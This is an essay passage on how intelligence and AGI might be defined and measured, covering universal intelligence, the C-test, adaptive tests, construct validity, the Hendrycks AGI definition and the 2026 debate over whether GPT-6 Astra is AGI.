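*general intelligence is not that definite*, an online essay, treats intelligence as a cluster of abilities with no single essence. It argues that human thinking consists of a great many separate inventions, including words, mathematical concepts and research methods, and that people keep adding more. It rejects the idea that a real mind is a computable approximation of AIXI, comparing this to calling some theorem an approximate grand formula for mathematics. The essay accepts talk of a rough scale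 of intelligence but finds no principled place to draw a line on it.

This fits the table well, because anyone who used the three numerical definitions to pick out minds would have to draw such a line. But the view has trouble explaining why people who are good at one kind of task are good at so many others, a difficulty conceded in a footnote to the essay. We would have less reason to expect such broad ability if thinking were only a collection of separate inventions.

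A pluralist says different purposes need different definitions. The best precedent is Carnap's work on probability, which Chen describes. Scholars had spent years criticising each other's definitions. Carnap looked at what they were trying to define and found two concepts: how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. He thought the two were not interchangeable and that no broader concept covered both.

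Intelligence may combine two concepts, as Carnap argued probability does. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, while the adult avoids many of the child's mistakes. Ng distinguishes what a system can do at a given time ("synchronic capability") from how well it moves on to new tasks ("diachronic capability"). We can use these concepts to describe the child and the adult completely without deciding which is more intelligent. The two capabilities are more closely connected than Carnap's two concepts, though, because fast learners usually end up with more ability.

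The case for pluralism is stronger for "mind" and "intelligence". Judging whether a system can do a job requires a measure of ability. But even a high score isn't enough to predict whether the system will start investigating things nobody asked it to, because that depends on what it seeks.

### Experts in 2026

Whether AI systems count as minds depends heavily on the definition, as current arguments about AI show. In September 2026 the magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, reports that they mostly considered machine and human intelligence fundamentally different. Emily Bender, for example, attributed the difference to how people attach meaning to words. Downes complains that the interviews don't explain what produces such differences, and suspects that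 the experts don't know how people attach meaning to words. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a Nature commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They argue that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once we make fair comparisons and avoid biases in favour of humans. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, by contrast, told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

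Some of this disagreement is about facts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun suggested in May 2026 that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini program, thought models still couldn't learn from experience, although he would probably have called them AGI seven years earlier. By September, Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person, which counts against both claims, at least for games.

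LeCun could answer that Astra's earlier training had prepared it for the games. If he and his critics agree about what Astra can do and how it was trained, more results won't settle their remaining dispute, which is about how much preparation a system can have and still count as intelligent.

If attaching meaning to words requires using a model of what the words refer to, researchers can check Bender's claim about meaning by looking for such a model inside a system. If attaching meaning requires something else, they can't check her claim until someone says what that is.

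### The case for a shared definition

Chen thinks the lack of agreement does practical harm. Companies release new models that users find less intelligent than the old ones. Journalists give AI systems IQ tests and college entrance exams as if the systems were people. Many people expect AI to overtake humans, but nobody can say clearly how wide the gap is.

Chen looks for a definition that everyone could use by applying Carnap's four criteria to six candidate definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. Prediction does well because it explains a lot and researchers can test it, but it leaves out how predictions lead to action and benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. He calls this the Extended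 Predictive Hypothesis.

The added clause excludes a brass machine that forecasts the tides, because the machine gains nothing from its forecasts. Natural selection doesn't count either, because it produces useful designs without predicting anything. But for language models, it's unclear whose "benefit" counts. When a model correctly forecasts a storm for a ship's captain, the captain benefits. If only the system's own benefit counts, the model may have no intelligence, however good its forecasts are. But if other people's benefit counts too, the brass machine is no longer excluded, because a captain can benefit from its forecasts.

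A shared definition would help with the problems Chen describes, even if it had faults like this one. People who use the same measure can find out whether they disagree about a system or only about a word. But they don't need one measure for every purpose. Hospitals could agree on one standard for comparing diagnostic programs, and biologists on another for comparing bacteria.

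## How can a system be tested against these definitions?

Chen's example of a bad definition of intelligence, the time a person takes to run 100 metres, would be very easy to test with a stopwatch. But the test would not show whether the definition had anything to do with intelligence. Universal intelligence is a serious candidate for a definition, but nobody can measure it exactly.

Whether a system meets a definition is a separate question from whether the definition captures intelligence. The difference matters most when a test gives a surprising result. If a system that seems stupid gets a high score, the test may not measure what the definition describes, the definition may not describe intelligence, or the system may be more intelligent than it seems.

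### Defining what nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because each environment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program for that environment. If we find a 500-bit program for an environment, we know that the environment's complexity is at most 500 bits. To show that it is exactly 500, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time before producing anything, and no general method can distinguish them all from programs that never will.

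Legg and Hutter reply that randomness has the same problem. Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence of digits as random when it has no significant regularity, or equivalently, when no program can compress it significantly. No finite set of tests can establish this. In practice people check a sequence for many statistical regularities, and a sequence that passes may still have deeper structure that the tests missed.

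Someone could instead define a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests. That definition would be easy to apply, but anyone could construct a sequence that follows a regular pattern and still passes. The digits of π, for instance, pass some simple tests. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should define a concept in the strongest and cleanest way, accept that our tests are limited, and improve the tests.

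The comparison with randomness is a good answer to the complaint that a definition is useless if nobody can compute it. But randomness has two advantages over intelligence. First, changing the reference machine shifts every complexity by a limited number of bits, which can't make an incompressible infinite sequence compressible, so people who use different machines still agree about which sequences are random, though they may disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. Second, a single short program that generates a sequence proves that the sequence isn't random, whereas a bad result in one environment proves very little about an agent's total score. A test of universal intelligence has to estimate that total from a sample of environments, so the choice of environments matters a great deal.

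### Letter puzzles with a measured difficulty

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had developed a usable test from related ideas in the late 1990s. His C-test consists of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests, except that each has a calculated complexity. In place of Kolmogorov complexity he used a measure due to Leonid Levin, which takes running time into account:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂ of the number of steps it takes.

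The complexity of a puzzle is the lowest total of any program for it, where the total is the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 40-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 40 + 10 = 50. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than 50 bits and finish in fewer than 2^50 steps, so the search is finite and the measure is computable.

These are some of the items that Legg and Hutter reproduce:

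| Complexity | Sequence | Missing letter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | a, ?, a, z, a, y, a | a |
| 9 | a, d, g, j, ? | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ? | g |
| 13 | a, y, w, ?, w, u, w, u, s | y |

The third puzzle interleaves two series. One runs backwards from a through z, y and x, and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e, g). In every puzzle the simplest explanation is much simpler than the alternatives. This makes the answers easy to mark and less sensitive to the choice of reference machine, because a small change in program lengths won't make a different answer the simplest.

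People who took the C-test got results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. But the calculations take a lot of computing. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

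Legg and Hutter's main objection to the C-test is that nothing the person taking it does changes the sequence, so the test can't measure how well she explores. Another problem is that a program can do well without being good at anything else. In 2003 Pritam Sanghi and David Dowe wrote simple programs to take ordinary IQ tests. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that the programs scored about as well as a human, and describes this as the first empirical demonstration that such tests are not valid for machines. The same kind of program could score well on the C-test.

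IQ tests work for people because a person who can continue a series of letters can usually do many other things too. Legg and Hutter point out that this doesn't hold for a machine that contains only routines for common IQ questions. Measuring each puzzle's difficulty more exactly doesn't solve this problem.

### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness avoid calculating the complexity of environments by sampling programs at random. They generate random bits until these form a complete program, let the agent interact with the environment that the program describes, and repeat this thousands of times. The agent's score is its average reward. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,024 draws and a particular 11-bit program about once in 2,048, so shorter programs count for more. If several programs describe the same environment, each adds to that environment's weight in the score.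 The testers know the length of each program they draw, but not the complexity of the environment it describes.

Legg and Veness had to depart from the definition in some ways to make this practical. Since a program may run forever, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, which left about 90%. They also replaced the limit on total reward with trials of a fixed length, because there is no general way to check whether a program respects the limit. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so an agent acting at random would average zero.

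Most of the agents were tested in 10,000 sampled environments. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the random agent scored lowest. A program that records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning did better. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest.

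This is the order that Legg and Veness expected. MC-AIXI did comparatively worse in shorter trials, apparently because its more elaborate model takes longer to learn, so the ranking depends partly on the length of the trials. Its score rose consistently when they let it plan more. When they let it learn from longer stretches of its history, the improvement seemed to stop at a length of eight. These results are some evidence that the score measures what it should, since more planning power ought to make an agent better at achieving goals.

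The evidence is limited to a few learning programs, and the researchers already had reason to expect how these would rank. No people took the test, and they might have found it very hard. When Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments, many of those with programs about 30 symbols long seemed quite incomprehensible to them. They concede that an experiment can't confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, only that an approximate form of the theory behaves as expected.

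### A test that adapts to whoever takes it

A test that uses a fixed sample of environments wastes most of its time if the agent finds them all trivial or all impossible. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They wanted it to work for any system, biological or artificial, at any level of intelligence and any speed.

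The anytime test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure and imposes conditions on the environments so that a small sample will be informative. An environment must respond at once, distinguish between better and worse agents, and be balanced, so that random behaviour earns nothing on average. These conditions exclude the palace where every action earns the maximum reward. They also exclude environments in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, which are common in theoretical work on AIXI. The test gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula, which inspired it, so it measures a somewhat different quantity.

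The 2010 paper gave a design and examples of suitable environments, and nobody had yet tried the test on people or machines.

### Twenty people and a simple program

A year later, *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reported the first trial. It used a simplified version of the test that did not adapt to the player or take account of speed. Twenty people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and the Q-learning algorithm took it.

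Each exercise took place in a small network of linked cells. Two computer-controlled characters, called Good and Evil, moved around the network by repeating a sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. Players could see everything in the network, but they had to work out which character was which and the pattern of moves. The seven exercises had 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 moves each, with 350 moves in all. At about four seconds a move, a person needs a little over 20 minutes to finish them.

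The people and the program were tested in the same environments. The program received a description of each cell's contents, while the people saw coloured squares, with arrows pointing up for a positive reward and down for a negative one. The symbols for Good and Evil had no obvious meaning, because a symbol like a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil.

On a scale from −1 to 1, where a random player would average zero, the program scored 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people scored 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and neither score changed significantly as the number of cells increased. With only 20 tests on each side, the result doesn't show that the two were equal. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published statistics runs from a lead of about 0.09 for the program to a lead of about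 0.05 for the people, which rules out the large human advantage that most readers would have expected.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also checked whether more complex exercises were harder. They estimated each exercise's complexity by using ordinary file-compression software to compress the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with significant correlations of −0.444 for the program and −0.257 for the people. The correlation may be weaker for people because they remember earlier exercises, whereas the researchers could reset the program before each one.

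The experiment favoured the program in some ways. The researchers had chosen its two main settings by trying 400 combinations in similar environments, 1,000 times each, while the people had no such training. Still, a longer or harder test might not have helped the people, because they found some of the more complex patterns very difficult and Q-learning usually needs many attempts to reach its best performance.

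The researchers do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that the test failed to reflect the real difference between it and a person. They are using the ordinary concept of intelligence to answer the second question, whether the test's idea of intelligence is the right one. A defender of universal intelligence could accept the scores instead. Legg and Hutter had suggested in 2007 that people might not score very much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

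The experiment is weak evidence against universal intelligence, because the prototype was a poor approximation of it. The prototype used only seven environments, all networks of cells with two characters who ignored what the player did. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the high weight the prototype gives simple environments, which the definition does too. Such environments have simple patterns and rarely let a player cooperate with others or build on what she has already learned. Legg and Veness likewise suspect that the program did well because algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns.

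Insa-Cabrera and colleagues would give more weight to environments that involve social skills and knowledge acquired step by step. That would probably put people well ahead of Q-learning. But if researchers keep changing the environments until people win, the result won't be evidence that people are more intelligent.

### Construct validity

This test apparently lacked what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure when nobody can observe that quality directly. A tester can measure a person's height with a tape measure, but has to infer her intelligence from her answers.

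*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard requirements for how the results of different tests should be related. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, which is convergent validity. They should also be less closely related to scores on tests of something else, which is discriminant validity. If scores on a mathematics test were as closely related to reading scores as to scores on other mathematics tests, the mathematics test might be measuring how well people understand the questions.

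Validity also depends on who takes the test. Sanghi and Dowe's work suggests that an IQ test can be valid for people but invalid for programs. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that a test might rank people and machines sensibly within each group but still fail to place both on one scale.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well tests of language models meet these standards. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a new benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring method. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

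About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. In 27%, the researchers chose at least some tasks because they were readily available. The reviewers' judgements were not perfectly reliable. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

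Bean and colleagues use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination to show what goes wrong with convenient tasks. The exam doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A language model could do well on these questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers, in which case the exam would overestimate its ability. Another benchmark might require answers in a complicated format and underestimate a model that reasoned correctly but misplaced a bracket.

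Their advice is to define the quality first, measure its parts separately, and test for anything else that could affect the score. A researcher who followed all of it would have a good test of whatever she had defined, but if she had defined intelligence as skill at arithmetic, the test would measure only arithmetic.

### General intelligence as a set of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper specifies this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by analysing which test scores tend to correlate.

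The definition has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means that a system has reached AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks that a system must be able to do and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions, so people can use the best tests available at the time. They advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar but different ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. They reported these scores for two OpenAI models:

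| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

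In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, although much stronger ones had appeared since.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition has the strength of taking its list of abilities from earlier theory. Nobody can drop an ability after seeing that a favourite model lacks it without openly revising the definition. The list also shows what a system is missing, unlike a single number such as universal intelligence.

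The total is harder to interpret. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking the plain average of the ten scores because a strong ability can then make up for a missing one. A system with no long-term memory could reach 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem. They say such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, which would hide the improvement between them.

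Researchers and critics also disagree about whether a system may use tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, they give a model no credit for memory if it rereads a very long record of a conversation because it can't form lasting memories. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a generally intelligent system could fail the test for this reason. A woman who relied on a diary to remember her appointments would get to all of them on time. A goal-based definition would give her full credit because it counts only results, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether she has the abilities that most people use to get those results.

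That choice makes their definition depend heavily on the human case. The ten abilities are listed separately because of how test scores vary among people, and machines' abilities may not divide up the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their examples are specific to English and that other weights would be reasonable. Their definition is a sensible explication of human-level AI but a bad one of intelligence in general, since an octopus would score close to zero.

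### Did GPT-6 Astra have general intelligence?

In September 2026 the disagreement over tests became public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, wrote, "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition, replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition.

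The AGI Society, a research association, responded by assessing Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The proposed tests vary widely. Turing's test requires human-like conversation. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which a language model without a body can't attempt. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten difficult tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

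Astra's results depended heavily on the test. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of business tasks with many steps. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its own reasoning it could keep. A reader who looked only at the games would conclude that general intelligence had advanced greatly. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on another broad measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor.

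Many of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra. For the Turing test, for instance, the comparison lists evidence from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. A more capable internal model produced the solution that OpenAI proposed that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, and Astra helped formalise and check the proof. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the Society concluded that the published evidence didn't yet justify saying that Astra had reached AGI. The missing test results don't show that it hadn't.

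In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict from much the same evidence. Its analysts judged Astra on three criteria, which were learning, collaboration and building tools. They admitted that its learning lasted only for a session and that its collaboration was unreliable, but they thought this was enough for an early form of AGI that needs close supervision. They also complained that critics keep making the requirements harder, and that several of Marcus's ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence.

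OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra succeeded at 41.4% of tasks on a business benchmark, which is not good evidence that it meets this definition. A high score in mathematics would add little evidence, because most economically valuable work isn't research mathematics.

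Forrester and the AGI Society mostly agreed about what Astra had done, but disagreed about what to require and who has to prove what. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says there will probably never be a single test, because of the "general" in "artificial general intelligence". If he is right, people who announce that AGI has arrived should at least say which tests they have in mind.

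### Testing whether a system seeks to understand

All of these tests measure what a system can do, as do the four kinds of evidence for understanding: prediction, achieving goals, explanation and re-creation. The proposed definition of a mind also requires a drive to understand, which is harder to test because setting a test gives the system a reason to act. If a pupil finds out how a clock works because a teacher told him to, the teacher learns that he can investigate clocks, but not whether he would ever have opened one by himself.

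Rewards, like instructions, make it hard to tell whether a system seeks to understand. An animal that explores a maze full of food may be curious or only hungry. The ten-ability definition doesn't resolve this problem for language models either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

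If investigating as a means to something else counts as seeking, part of the problem is solved. A tester can set a task that a system will do much better if it first finds something out, without telling the system so, and see whether it investigates. The ARC-AGI-3 games are such a test, because they come without instructions. A system that explores them well has some disposition to seek understanding when that helps it win.

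To test for curiosity that serves no other goal, we would have to leave the system alone with no reward to earn. Suppose we give it three screens. One shows random noise, another a pattern it has already mastered, and the third a pattern it could learn but hasn't yet. A system that seeks surprise will watch the noise, while one that seeks information gain or compression progress will watch the third screen until it has learned the pattern and then stop. We could also deduct reward for each look and measure how much the system will give up for knowledge it can't use.

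Even this experiment could mislead us. We have to know which patterns the system can learn, because a pattern that is too hard for it will look like more noise. How much it will give up for knowledge is also ambiguous, since a sensible agent may expect almost any knowledge to be useful one day. And a language model that has read thousands of stories about curious people may choose the third screen because a curious character would. We could look for the difference in what the system does next. A system that seeks to understand should use what it saw to improve its model and use that model to choose its next observation, while one that only imitates curiosity might keep asking questions without using the answers.

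A negative result is even harder to interpret. One success at a difficult task is enough to show that a system has an ability, provided that luck and memorised answers can't explain it. But a system that ignores all three screens may have no curiosity, or it may have found nothing on them worth knowing. The retired heating engineer, who would get up in the night to find out why her boiler was making a strange noise, would probably ignore them too.
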